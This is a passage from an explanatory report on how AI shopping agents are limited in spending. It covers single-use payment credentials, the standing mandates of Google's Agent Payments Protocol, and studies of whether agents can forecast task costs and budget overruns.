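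It is less clear whether a seller can make two charges that add up to $80. A shop might send the jacket and a pair of gloves separately and charge $50 for one parcel and $30 for the other. OpenAI describes the credential as single-use, which suggests that the second charge should fail. But its definition of `one_time` rules out use in "other flows" and allows use up to the maximum amount, which could permit both charges. Stripe keeps a running total of what the seller has collected, and its programming library also has a field for an interval after which the limit resets. Under either reading, the buyer pays at most $80 for this order.

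The $95 charge might come from a dishonest shop, or from shipping or tax added late in the checkout. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* warns that some checkouts show these costs only after the agent enters card details. The guide covers Link Agent Wallet, a Stripe product that lets an agent pay at ordinary online shops. The agent submits a request naming the seller and the amount, the customer approves it on a website or in an app, and the agent receives a credential for that purchase, often a one-time card number.

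If a charge exceeds the approved amount, the agent has to create a new request for the correct total. If the agent finds a higher price before using the card, it can instead raise the existing request, say from $80 to $95, but the customer has to approve again. If Stripe can't raise the amount, the original $80 approval still stands.

A developer who finds these second questions annoying could have the agent request $100 at the start. The late shipping charge would then go through, but so would $20 of extras the buyer never saw.

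The jacket in the wrong size passes the payment checks because the allowance identifies the order but doesn't list its contents. If ChatGPT puts a small in the cart, the buyer can catch the mistake only on the approval screen. In Link Agent Wallet, the agent writes that screen's description, which must be at least 100 characters long, and an itemised list is optional. An agent that mistook the small for a medium would probably describe it as a medium. The buyer would approve it, every payment check would pass, and the buyer would discover the mistake when the parcel arrived.

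### Who uses these credentials

OpenAI launched the protocol with Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT, but it disappointed shops. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart's conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's website. In March 2026, OpenAI told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that Instant Checkout was moving into apps within ChatGPT and that the protocol would remain the infrastructure connecting buyers and sellers. Forrester, a research firm, finds that most sellers with such apps seem to send customers to their own websites to pay, so the protocol's credentials have a smaller role than OpenAI first planned.

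Other companies still support the design. Adyen, a Stripe competitor, has implemented the same allowance fields, and Checkout.com describes its own single-use version in *Agentic Commerce Protocol*.

Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily spending through Link Agent Wallet rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November 2026, with travel accounting for more than 40% of the latest week's total. Stripe hasn't disclosed the starting amount. Agents still handle very little shopping overall. About 500 of roughly 320 million Uber rides and orders in the last week of October came through AI agents, or about one in 640,000.

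The card networks have their own credentials for agents. In Visa's developer guide *Intelligent Commerce* (2025), the customer describes what they want, perhaps with a limit such as $150 for running shoes, and the agent returns a list of options. After the customer picks one, the agent requests a credential and must state the total, currency and merchant. Parts of the system were still in a pilot when Visa published the guide. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* adds that users can set dollar limits and permitted types of merchant, which load directly into Visa's payment network, and this would make them hard caps. Mastercard's account of Agent Pay puts more emphasis on identity. A shop's website verifies that Mastercard has approved the agent, and the agent then enters a one-off code in the normal card form. That check establishes who is paying but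 doesn't limit the amount. A company can add a limit through the card behind the credential. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards with a spending limit for each agent, from which Visa or Mastercard can create an agent credential.

OpenAI adopted the networks' credentials for ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on 13 November 2026 for Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number only after this approval. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* notes that each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised, which could help settle a dispute over a wrong item.

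A valid credential doesn't guarantee that a purchase goes through. Shops have spent years setting up their fraud systems to block automated checkouts, and Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports that those systems may decline legitimate agents too. Stripe can give a seller risk scores, including one for the likelihood that a bot is using the credential, even though the credential is meant for bots.

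### What the agent still has to work out

Having the buyer approve an exact purchase solves most of the problem caused by an implicit price limit. The hard cap in the earlier formula becomes the price *p* on the approval screen, so there is no overspending if the buyer approves only when *p* is no higher than the implicit limit *r*.

The buyer never has to put a number on *r*. They only have to decide whether this price is acceptable, which is much easier.

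The agent still chooses what to propose, and a user asked to approve a purchase can't see a better option that the agent left out, such as the same jacket for $55 at another shop. Visa's list of options helps only if the agent puts good ones on it, and three luxury hotels would not have helped the solo traveller in the HotelQuEST study.

Bad proposals also take up the buyer's time. If each proposal has an independent probability *q* of being acceptable, the agent needs an average of 1/*q* proposals to get one approved, which is two if it is right half the time and ten if it is right a tenth of the time. A sensible agent would learn from each refusal and need fewer. By the seventh or eighth hotel, many people would rather book the room themselves, and some would approve a room they didn't much like just to be finished. Inferring the implicit limit is therefore still useful, but a wrong guess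 usually wastes a few seconds of the buyer's time instead of a few hundred dollars.

The credential doesn't limit the cost of running the model, and it helps only if the agent has no other way to pay. Fowler's Instacart account had a saved card, so Operator could have bought the eggs even if he had also had the strictest wallet available.

The buyer still has to be available to approve purchases. Stripe gives customers 30 minutes to answer a request in Link Agent Wallet, and its command-line tool stops waiting after ten by default. If an agent finds a cheap hotel room at 3 a.m., its request will probably expire while the traveller is asleep.

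Many shoppers may not mind having to approve each purchase. Inc. Russia cites research by Kantar, a market research company, in which two thirds of shoppers used AI at least sometimes to choose products but more than half preferred to make the final decision themselves. But OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, by approving them in advance within limits on spending, category or period. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already has reusable mandates for buyers who won't be there to approve the final price.

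## Standing mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for approving an agent's purchases in advance. The user approves a mandate that limits what the agent may buy, and the agent can then pay without asking again as long as each purchase stays within the limits. For example, an agent that finds a cheap hotel room at 3 a.m. can book it while the traveller sleeps, but only if the traveller has already approved a mandate that covers it.

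Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents "Human Not Present" payments as a main addition and gives the example of buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. The new version replaces the cart and intent mandates of 2025 with a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, though the old names still appear in Larmanjat and Vighetti's slides, *AI in payments innovation*.

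Suppose a woman about to travel for a month tells her agent, "Keep Dad stocked with groceries while I'm away." She doesn't mention a budget. The agent proposes four weekly orders from one grocer, costing at most $60 each and $200 in total.

### Who drafts, displays, signs and checks

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles.

| Role | What it does | In the example |
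|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Drafts the mandates, finds products and places orders | The daughter's AI agent |
| Trusted surface | Shows the mandates to the user and obtains approval | A screen in her wallet app |
| Credential provider | Checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential | The wallet company |
| Merchant | Checks the Checkout Mandate and supplies the goods | The grocer |
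| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the credential fits the order and processes the payment | The grocer's payment company |

One company can play several or all of these roles. The shopping agent is expected to use a language model, but AP2 forbids the trusted surface from using one. The other three roles may use a model to communicate, but must run their checks in ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time.

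The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each has an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, while a closed mandate authorises one particular order at one price. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly, much as a shopper approves the exact purchase behind a single-use credential. If the user will be away, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a longer process:

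1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. The trusted surface displays them. The user approves with, for example, a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
3. The user leaves. Later, the agent fills a cart, and the grocer returns a signed record of the order.
4. The agent drafts closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider checks the open and closed Payment Mandates and releases a payment credential.
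6. The grocer checks the open and closed Checkout Mandates against the order and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the credential and mandates match the order. It returns a signed receipt for the payment, and the grocer returns one for the order.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the signed text. This means the agent can't raise the $60 to $90 after the daughter approves it. The open mandates also identify the agent's key, so no other agent can use them. Both closed mandates contain the same fingerprint of the grocer's order, which ties the payment to that order.

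At step 2, AP2 lets the daughter sign with her own key, or lets the company that provides the agent sign for her once its trusted surface has obtained her approval. The second option is simpler for users, but sellers and wallets then have to trust that the company did ask her. The company must also keep its key out of the agent's reach.

The agent shares with each party only the limits that party needs to check. The grocer doesn't have to learn that this customer would pay up to $60, which should reassure people who hesitate to tell a seller their budget. But a grocer that processes its own payments would also receive the Payment Mandate.

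### The limits a mandate can contain

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints, of which five matter most for spending.

| Constraint | Rule for each payment | Father's groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The amount is within the range and in the right currency | At most $60 |
| Budget | The amount plus all earlier payments is no more than the maximum | $200 |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within the limit | Weekly, four times |
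| Allowed payees | The seller is on the list | One grocer |
| Execution date | The payment date is within the period | 1 to 31 March |

The remaining constraints limit which cards or accounts the agent can use and which companies can start a bank transfer, and they link the Payment Mandate to its Checkout Mandate. A payment must satisfy every constraint in the mandate, and a verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed.

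The Checkout Mandate can limit which shops the agent buys from and which items it buys. For each item, the agent lists the acceptable product codes and a quantity, and the order must match the list with nothing missing or extra. This could catch the wrong-size jacket that passed every check on a single-purchase credential. If the mandate lists only the code for the medium, the shop has to refuse an order for the small.

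It is less useful for the father's groceries. AP2's item rule doesn't support spreading one open Checkout Mandate over several orders, and a later version would need a way to prevent duplicates before it could. The agent could leave out the item list and name only the grocer, but then $55 of steak would satisfy the mandate as well as a week's food would. A merchant that finds a request too vague can also require the user to come back and confirm it, which would be inconvenient if the daughter is on a plane.

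### Four weeks of groceries

The first three orders are all under $60, a week apart and from the right grocer. The table gives two possible orders for the final week.

| Date | Order | Total including this order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | $55 | $55 | Passes |
| 14 March | $58 | $113 | Passes |
| 21 March | $52 | $165 | Passes |
| 28 March, larger order | $40 | $205 | Fails, because $205 is over the budget |
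| 28 March, smaller order | $35 | $200 | Passes, because the total may equal the budget |

The $40 order would be the cheapest of the month so far, and it meets every other limit. The budget is stricter than the other limits because four $60 payments would total $240.

If the agent tries the $40 order and then cuts it to $35, the result depends on whether the verifier counts the rejected attempt. AP2 measures the weekly interval from the previous "presentation" of a mandate, meaning the last time the agent submitted one, but doesn't specify whether a rejected submission counts. If it does, the agent has to wait until 4 April to try again. By then the execution period has ended, and the new attempt might also count as a fifth use. If only approved payments count, the $35 order can go through the same day. The agent can avoid the problem by adding up its earlier receipts and removing $5 of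 groceries before it submits anything.

The budget rule also does not account for refunds. If the grocer refunds $20 for spoiled fruit from the second order, the verifier still counts the full $58, and the $40 order fails even though the daughter has spent only $145 after the refund.

### Why the verifier needs a memory

A credential provider can check the amount, seller and date of a payment from the mandates alone, but to check the budget it also needs a record of earlier payments. The closed mandate for the last order contains the $40, and the open mandate contains the $200, but neither contains the $165 the agent has already spent. Without that record, a verifier would approve $40, and then another $40 the week after. AP2 therefore requires whoever evaluates the budget to keep a running total and add each amount after approving it. Checking recurrence requires a similar record of when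 and how often the agent has used the mandate.

Keeping this record is easy if one wallet company handles every payment. If the mandate allows two cards from two companies, each company might approve up to $200 because it counts only its own payments. Microsoft fixed the same fault in TokenOps with a shared ledger. A card network that processed every payment could keep a shared ledger for AP2, but the specification doesn't describe how independent credential providers would share a total.

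Some of the work also falls on the shopping agent. It has to choose which mandate applies to an order, store the receipts, and stop using a mandate once it has served its purpose. For an ordinary purchase, it must not submit a second order under the same mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first. Otherwise an agent asked to buy one pair of shoes could order a pair from each of two shops, and both orders might meet every limit. (Repeat purchases have to be an exception to this rule, or the father would get only one delivery.)

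AP2 suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before it is signed with the agent's key, and it requires developers to prevent the language model from altering the receipts. These precautions matter because the credential provider is allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping payments.

The agent's developer should also let users review their active mandates and send them notifications. AP2 recommends giving each mandate the earliest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task. Its sample mandates expire after an hour, which is long enough to buy a pair of shoes. Four weekly grocery orders span at least three weeks, so the daughter's mandate has to remain valid while her father's needs and the grocer's prices change.

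### Dollars or cents

AP2's documentation is inconsistent about the unit for the amount limit. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. A complete sample mandate elsewhere in the documentation has a maximum of 20000 for a $199 pair of shoes, so the intended unit is almost certainly cents.

A developer who copied the wrong example could misread every limit by a factor of 100. If the daughter's agent writes 60 for $60 and the credential provider reads it as cents, the maximum is 60 cents, so every order fails and the father gets no groceries. If the agent correctly writes 6000 and the provider reads it as dollars, each payment can be as large as $6,000.

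The budget might still limit the loss to $200, but its definition is even less clear. The maximum is a "number" with no unit, and the example value is 1000.00. If a provider reads a budget of 20000 cents as dollars, the total limit becomes $20,000.

The daughter might not be able to spot the mistake. If the trusted surface reads 6000 as cents and the credential provider reads it as dollars, she approves a $60 limit on the screen and the provider enforces a limit of $6,000. The mandate's signature doesn't prevent this, because it protects the number but doesn't establish the unit. A strict program would reject 100.50 because it isn't a whole number, and developers could find the other errors by testing each other's software on the same few payments.

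### How the agent arrives at $60

One of AP2's principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". Sellers and payment companies should be able to check signed limits instead of trusting a model's interpretation of a conversation. This works well for them. When the $40 order arrives, the credential provider adds $40 to $165 and refuses the payment, without having to guess whether the daughter would mind.

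But the daughter never mentioned $60 or $200. Under AP2, the shopping agent assembles the mandates after it has determined what the user wants it to do, but how it determines this is outside the protocol's scope. The agent still has to infer her implicit limit, but now does so when it drafts the mandate.

This is a better time to guess in some respects. The daughter is still there to correct the figure, and no money has been spent. The agent also guesses once instead of at every checkout, so later mistakes can't gradually raise the limit.

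The drawback is that the agent has to choose a limit before it knows the prices. Suppose the father's weekly grocery costs are normally distributed, with an average of $50 and a standard deviation of $6. A $60 maximum would then block about 5% of orders, and about 18% of four-week trips would have at least one blocked order. An agent might set the total at $200, four times the weekly average, but that would be too low about half the time, even ignoring the weekly maximum. A total of $220 would be too low in only about 5% of trips.

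A developer can easily reduce failed orders by having the agent draft looser limits. If the limits were $70 a week and $250 in total, almost no orders would fail. The user would have less protection, but a developer who measures success by completed orders wouldn't notice.

The agent may have to infer a limit even when the user states a price. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The $1,000 can go straight into the mandate, but AP2 has no constraint for "close to the main stage," so the agent has to decide which seats are close enough and list their codes. It also has to decide whether the user would rather have good seats for $600 or slightly better ones for $990.

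Fixed numbers also poorly reflect how people think about money. The daughter might accept a $75 order in the week of her father's birthday but find $58 excessive for a week when he is staying with a friend. AP2 lets developers define new constraints, such as a maximum of 10% above the usual bill. But a verifier must refuse any constraint it doesn't recognise, so a new one is useful only where the companies that check it have added support.

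The agent still has to infer what the user wants after the user signs the mandate. It chooses the groceries each week, so it can overspend within the cap. AP2's security guidance claims only that enforcing the constraints limits the worst case, even if the agent chooses badly.

### Approving a limit instead of a price

AP2's main safeguard against a badly drafted mandate is the user's approval on the trusted surface. The agent has to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user has to confirm both the purchase and that the agent may go ahead alone. The trusted surface contains no language model, so as long as it displays the mandate faithfully, the agent can't show the user terms that differ from those in the mandate.

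This should work well for clear misunderstandings. If the agent had drafted $600 a week instead of $60, the daughter would probably notice. Correcting a proposed figure is also easier than coming up with one.

But a standing mandate is harder to judge than a single purchase at a known price. The daughter sees a maximum of $60 for groceries nobody has chosen yet. She may expect to pay about $45 and regard the extra $15 as room for an expensive week. If the limit were $100, she might approve that too, assuming the agent wouldn't normally spend so much. Refusing would mean writing another request, while approving a loose limit has no immediate downside for her.

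If people approve loose limits for this reason, the safeguard is weak. Every verifier would correctly pass a $95 order under a $100 maximum. The mandate would cap the daughter's loss, but below that cap she would be relying on the agent's restraint, as she would with no mandate. It is unclear how carefully people will read these screens, particularly after approving dozens of them.

People are even less likely to notice a missing limit. AP2 doesn't require an open Payment Mandate to include an amount range, a budget, a number of repeat purchases or an expiry date. A mandate for $60 a week at one grocer looks reasonable, but without a total, a count or an end date it would allow $3,120 of spending in a year. A trusted surface could help by showing the most the mandate could cost, such as "up to $200 by 31 March", and warning the user when there is no maximum.

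It could also mark which numbers the user gave and which ones the agent chose. The daughter would then know to look closely at the $60. AP2's mandates have no field for this, so a limit the agent guessed looks the same as one the user dictated.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, conclude more generally that a valid signature doesn't by itself show that a payment matches what the user intended.

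### Signed mandates as evidence in a dispute

AP2's designers also want the mandates to help settle disputes. Today a bank may have only the customer's word that they didn't approve a purchase. With AP2, the bank or card network can collect the two mandates and their receipts, check the signatures, and recalculate the fingerprint that links the payment to the order. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, describes mandates as "a durable record of consent". They help show what the user authorised and whether the payment stayed within that authorisation.

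This evidence would help the daughter if the grocer had charged $65 or the money had gone to another shop. But if she disputes the $58 order because it was mostly cheese, the evidence helps the grocer, because she approved payments of up to $60 and the mandates don't include her original request. A clear record can therefore make it harder to recover money that the agent spent badly but within the limits.

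In such a case, AP2 supplies evidence and leaves the rules on who should pay to the payment networks. Google Wallet doesn't handle refunds for purchases made by Google's assistant Gemini, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*, so customers have to go to the seller or their bank. For a separate Gemini feature that operates Android apps, Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* says that users are responsible for the feature's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. If companies apply the same rule to mandates, users will have to pay for purchases made under a limit that the agent drafted badly and they approved too quickly.

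### Who runs AP2 and who uses it

Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, best known for passkeys, which replace passwords, in April 2026. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing payment specifications based on AP2 and on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a related format for proving what a user authorised (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Another group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how agents identify themselves. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, remarks that the donation also helps Google stay deeply involved in the field.

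PYMNTS's *Google's Agentic Wallet* reports that Google built AP2 with more than 60 partners, including PayPal, Mastercard and American Express. According to EMARKETER's *Walmart's OnePay integrates with Google's agentic protocol*, Walmart's financial app OnePay has adopted AP2 as a credential provider and will help users set spending limits and choose merchants. But Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system in 2026 because no complete public deployment was available.

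That changed in November, when Gemini began using AP2 for purchases. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* says users can set "a hard spending cap upfront" and that Gemini is designed to stay within their budget. It doesn't specify whether a credential provider enforces the cap or only the agent does, so the cap may not be hard in the strict sense. Gemini is also designed to get the user's confirmation or pre-approval before it clicks "Buy". Users can choose "Always allow" for routine steps. Google's example is adding cereal to a cart, which is much less risky than paying for it.

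Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, puts the Gemini app's monthly users at more than a billion, although Google didn't say in its announcement where the payment feature is available. Users can follow these purchases on a new Google Wallet page called Agents, which requires a US payment profile, according to Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*. For each active task, the page shows the budget, the expiry date and the permitted shops, according to TecnoAndroid. These are much the same limits as in an open mandate, so a user who set them too loosely has a chance to notice. To change a task, the user has to cancel it and create another.

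Engadget's *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* (2026) reports that Amazon, Delta and United Airlines have banned AI agents from shopping on their platforms. But someone from Amazon is a vice-chair of FIDO's group on agent identification, so the company may be leaving open the possibility of allowing agents later.

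## Whether agents can tell when a task will exceed its budget

When a task can't be finished within its budget, a cap limits the loss, but the user still pays for everything up to the cap. An agent could save much of that money by warning early that the task will exceed its budget. Researchers have mostly tested this ability with tokens, which are easy to count exactly.

### The same task at different prices

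Forecasting a task's cost is hard partly because the cost varies between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models each make four attempts at all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real faults in open-source software. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many as another.

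The extra tokens rarely improved the work. Accuracy rose slightly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the run that used the next fewest, then levelled off. In the runs that used many tokens, the agents kept viewing and editing the same files, much like the looping agents in Khan's catalogue.

Human estimates of difficulty don't help much either. Experts estimated how long each problem would take a professional developer. On 6.7% of the problems they put at under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average problem they put at over an hour. A user who assumes that a small job will use few tokens can therefore be badly wrong.

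Bai and colleagues also let the models inspect the code and run commands, then asked them to forecast their own token use before starting the task. The correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39, a level at which forecasts account for about 15% of the variation in use. All eight models tended to underestimate.

GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on a forecast, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice the task's cost.

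Costs varied less in 2,700 runs of a newer model, Kimi K3, on five problems from the same test. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports that the costs of repeated runs with identical instructions typically differed by a factor of about 1.34. If a typical run costs $1, roughly two thirds of runs should cost between 75 cents and $1.34. Cutting the instructions down to a plain description of the problem raised the cost by 30% on average.

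Smékal also found that running the task once on a cheap setting gives a better forecast. One such trial cost 11 cents and cut the typical error in predicting the task's cost under other instructions and settings from 161% to 36%. That is good value for a company that will run the task hundreds of times, but someone who needs one fault fixed gains little, because the trial run has probably fixed it already.

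### Replaying a run turn by turn

A forecast made at the start of a task can't use what the agent learns while working. *BAGEN* (short for "Budget-Aware Agent"; Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can forecast their costs partway through a task.

They distinguish between an agent's internal budget, which covers the tokens it uses to reason and act, and its external budget, which covers what its actions use up in the world, such as money, time or storage space. The conference traveller's agent draws on its internal budget when it compares hotels and on its external budget when it books a room.

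The test works by replaying recorded runs:

1. The agent attempts the task without a budget limit, and the researchers record each turn and its cost.
2. They give the same model the record up to the end of the first turn, a summary of the spending so far, and a budget for the whole task.
3. The model gives a range for the remaining cost, or answers "impossible" if it expects the task not to succeed within the budget.
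4. The researchers repeat the question for every later turn except the last, and compare each answer with what actually happened.

Replaying the run keeps the cost of forecasting separate from the cost of the task.

For a successful run, a range scores points only if it contains the actual remaining usage *R*. Its score is then 1 − width/*R*, with a minimum of zero, so a model can't score well by giving a very wide range. If the agent needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8, while a range of 500 to 1,500 scores zero because its width equals *R*.

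| Environment | The agent's job | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that take several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Fix faults in real software | Tokens, based on the median run |
| Warehouse | Manage an electronics supplier for about five months | Money, time and storage space |

Warehouse uses sales data from a real American distributor. The agent tries to make as much cash as possible, so a run has no natural pass or fail. The researchers therefore gave each finished run a cash target and three spending limits, chosen so that half the runs met them.

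The study tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each model made 128 runs in every environment except SWE-bench, where it made 64, for a total of 2,240. The models used little or no reasoning before answering, which may have made their forecasts worse.

### Optimistic forecasts and late warnings

The model that performed best on a task was often not the best at forecasting the task's cost. On SWE-bench, Opus solved the most problems (71.9%), but Gemini was better at judging whether a run would succeed. GPT-5.2 gave the most reliable ranges for remaining cost, which contained the true value 44.3% of the time, compared with 30.3% for Opus.

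Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and forecasting, but they attach that figure to different measures in different places. In their published results, the correlation between success and range accuracy is about 0.44 across the 15 pairs of model and environment that have a success rate. Both correlations are too weak for a user to assume that the most capable model will give good cost warnings.

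In all 20 pairs, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, and weaker models' estimates were more optimistic. Underestimating is usually worse for the user, because an agent that expects to spend $3 but needs $8 starts work without a warning. An overestimate at worst leads the agent to ask an unnecessary question.

The warnings also came late. On runs that ended in failure, models that had used 60% of the budget still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. With a $10 budget, a warning at that point saves at most $2.

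The models revised their forecasts as they went, but not always for the better. On Sokoban, Gemini's score for judging feasibility was 22 points higher over all turns than on the first turn alone, while Qwen's score on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower by the same comparison.

In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with simple arithmetic that assumes each remaining turn will cost the average of the turns so far. If the supplier has spent $300,000 in three of twelve turns, the estimate for the other nine is $900,000. The models usually forecast storage space better than the arithmetic did, but the arithmetic was often about as good at forecasting spending, and ordinary software can do it for almost nothing.

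### Stopping a run on the agent's own forecast

Even a flawed forecast can save money if software uses it to end runs early. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

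Claude Opus 4.7 was the most cautious about giving up:

| Environment | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1 of 31 | 3.5% | 0 |
| Sokoban | 9 of 56 | 10.8% | 0 |
| SWE-bench | 7 of 18 | 29.1% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 45 of 64 | 41.9% | 50 |
| All four | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 50 |

The reported false-abort rate for Opus, 2.2% (50 wrong answers out of 2,234), probably understates the risk. All 50 came from Warehouse, where the count of 1,280 answers seems to include answers from the 64 failed runs. Only about 640 answers can have come from successful runs, and 50 out of 640 is 7.8%.

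A single wrong answer ends a run, and the model answers about ten times per run in Warehouse. If the errors were independent, a 7.8% rate would stop more than half of the good runs. The reported drop in successful runs is much smaller, at most about 19 of a model's 448 runs, so the wrong answers were probably concentrated in a few runs.

Outside Warehouse, Opus never stopped a good run, but it caught only 17 of 105 failures. A user could safely leave such a check on, but could not expect it to save much.

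Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of each lost success. If every run costs $1, saving 28.2% on 169 failed runs comes to about $48. If the policy also stops seven runs that would have succeeded, near the low end of the reported range, it pays only if each lost success is worth less than about $6.80. If it stops 19, each must be worth less than about $2.50. Those losses may be acceptable for a puzzle the agent can try again, but not for a repair that keeps a shop's website running.

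These savings also exclude the cost of the forecasts, but *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes it. In the study, models read the latest steps of a programming run at regular intervals and estimated the chance that it would fail. On SWE-bench Verified, 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive model, cost $28.44, and having the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol check them would have cost another $33.20. When Luna checked its own runs, the cost per solved problem still rose by 8.4%.

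Liang and colleagues derive a simple condition for when checking pays. Let *g* be the share of running costs that early stopping avoids, *m* the cost of the checks as a share of running costs, and *k* the share of successful runs it stops by mistake. The cost per solved task falls only if

*g* > *m* + *k*.

If the checks add 10% to the bill and stop 5% of the good runs, early stopping has to save more than 15% of the running costs to break even.

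Their own solution is a group of small models trained on finished runs to detect signs of failure. Checking the same 425 runs with these models cost 44 cents. This kept 99% of the successful runs and lowered the cost per solved problem by 4.5%, although it caught only 5% of the failures.

The savings were larger on SWE-bench Pro, where the runs cost more. There the small models cut the cost per solved problem by 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24% for Luna, but they stopped 28% of the Luna runs that would have succeeded. A company with thousands of interchangeable tasks might accept that trade, but a person with one task probably wouldn't.

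### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues also tried to improve forecasting in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, by training it on Sokoban puzzles. Before training, its feasibility predictions were correct only 25.5% of the time. Half the test cases were feasible, so giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%.

The model's accuracy rose to about 90% after it was trained on examples with correct answers. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn the right form of answer. Its score before training was well below chance, which fits that explanation.

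Estimating how many tokens a task would take was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the actual number in 10.5% of feasible cases. Further training that rewarded narrow, correct ranges raised this to 47%, though the midpoint was typically off by 28%. Other versions were trained to give ranges 2,000 tokens wide, which contained the actual number at least 89% of the time but are of little use for a puzzle with a budget of 2,500 tokens.

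When the researchers trained the model with rewards but without the initial examples, it learned to answer "impossible" every time. Those answers were correct on exactly half the test cases but useless for forecasting.

Training worked better in some environments than others. The ranges contained the true value 78.5% of the time for Warehouse costs and 56.7% for Search-R1, but never for SWE-bench, which is the closest of the four to work people pay agents to do. Models trained on Sokoban or Search-R1 kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on the other, so a company would probably have to train a forecaster on its own kind of task.

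In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the same small model to state its confidence at each step of a task. Before training, its confidence was barely related to success. After training, its confidence was higher at a step from a successful run than at one from a failed run in 68% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the environment.

The trained agent was better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. That helps it decide whether to start a task, but is much less help in deciding when to give up.

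### Forecasts by newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer models since Lin and colleagues ran their tests, and the later measurements don't all agree.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared models' forecasts of token use with those of a small statistical program trained on records of past runs. The models and the program each gave ranges meant to contain the actual token use 90% of the time.

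| Forecaster | Accurate ranges at the start | Accurate ranges during the run |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 52.7% | 77.0% |
| Trained program | 82.0% | 91.2% |

The program also makes no extra model calls, so its forecasts take very little compute. But it needs relevant records. On an unfamiliar kind of task, its forecasts had larger errors than the model's own until the researchers gave it 20 example tasks.

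Ouyang and colleagues then replayed recorded runs and used the program's forecasts to decide when to stop each one. This method used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. They didn't measure how many of those runs had solved the task.

Three newer models made the opposite mistake when they forecast time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed the models on the same tasks in separate runs.

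| Model | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times |

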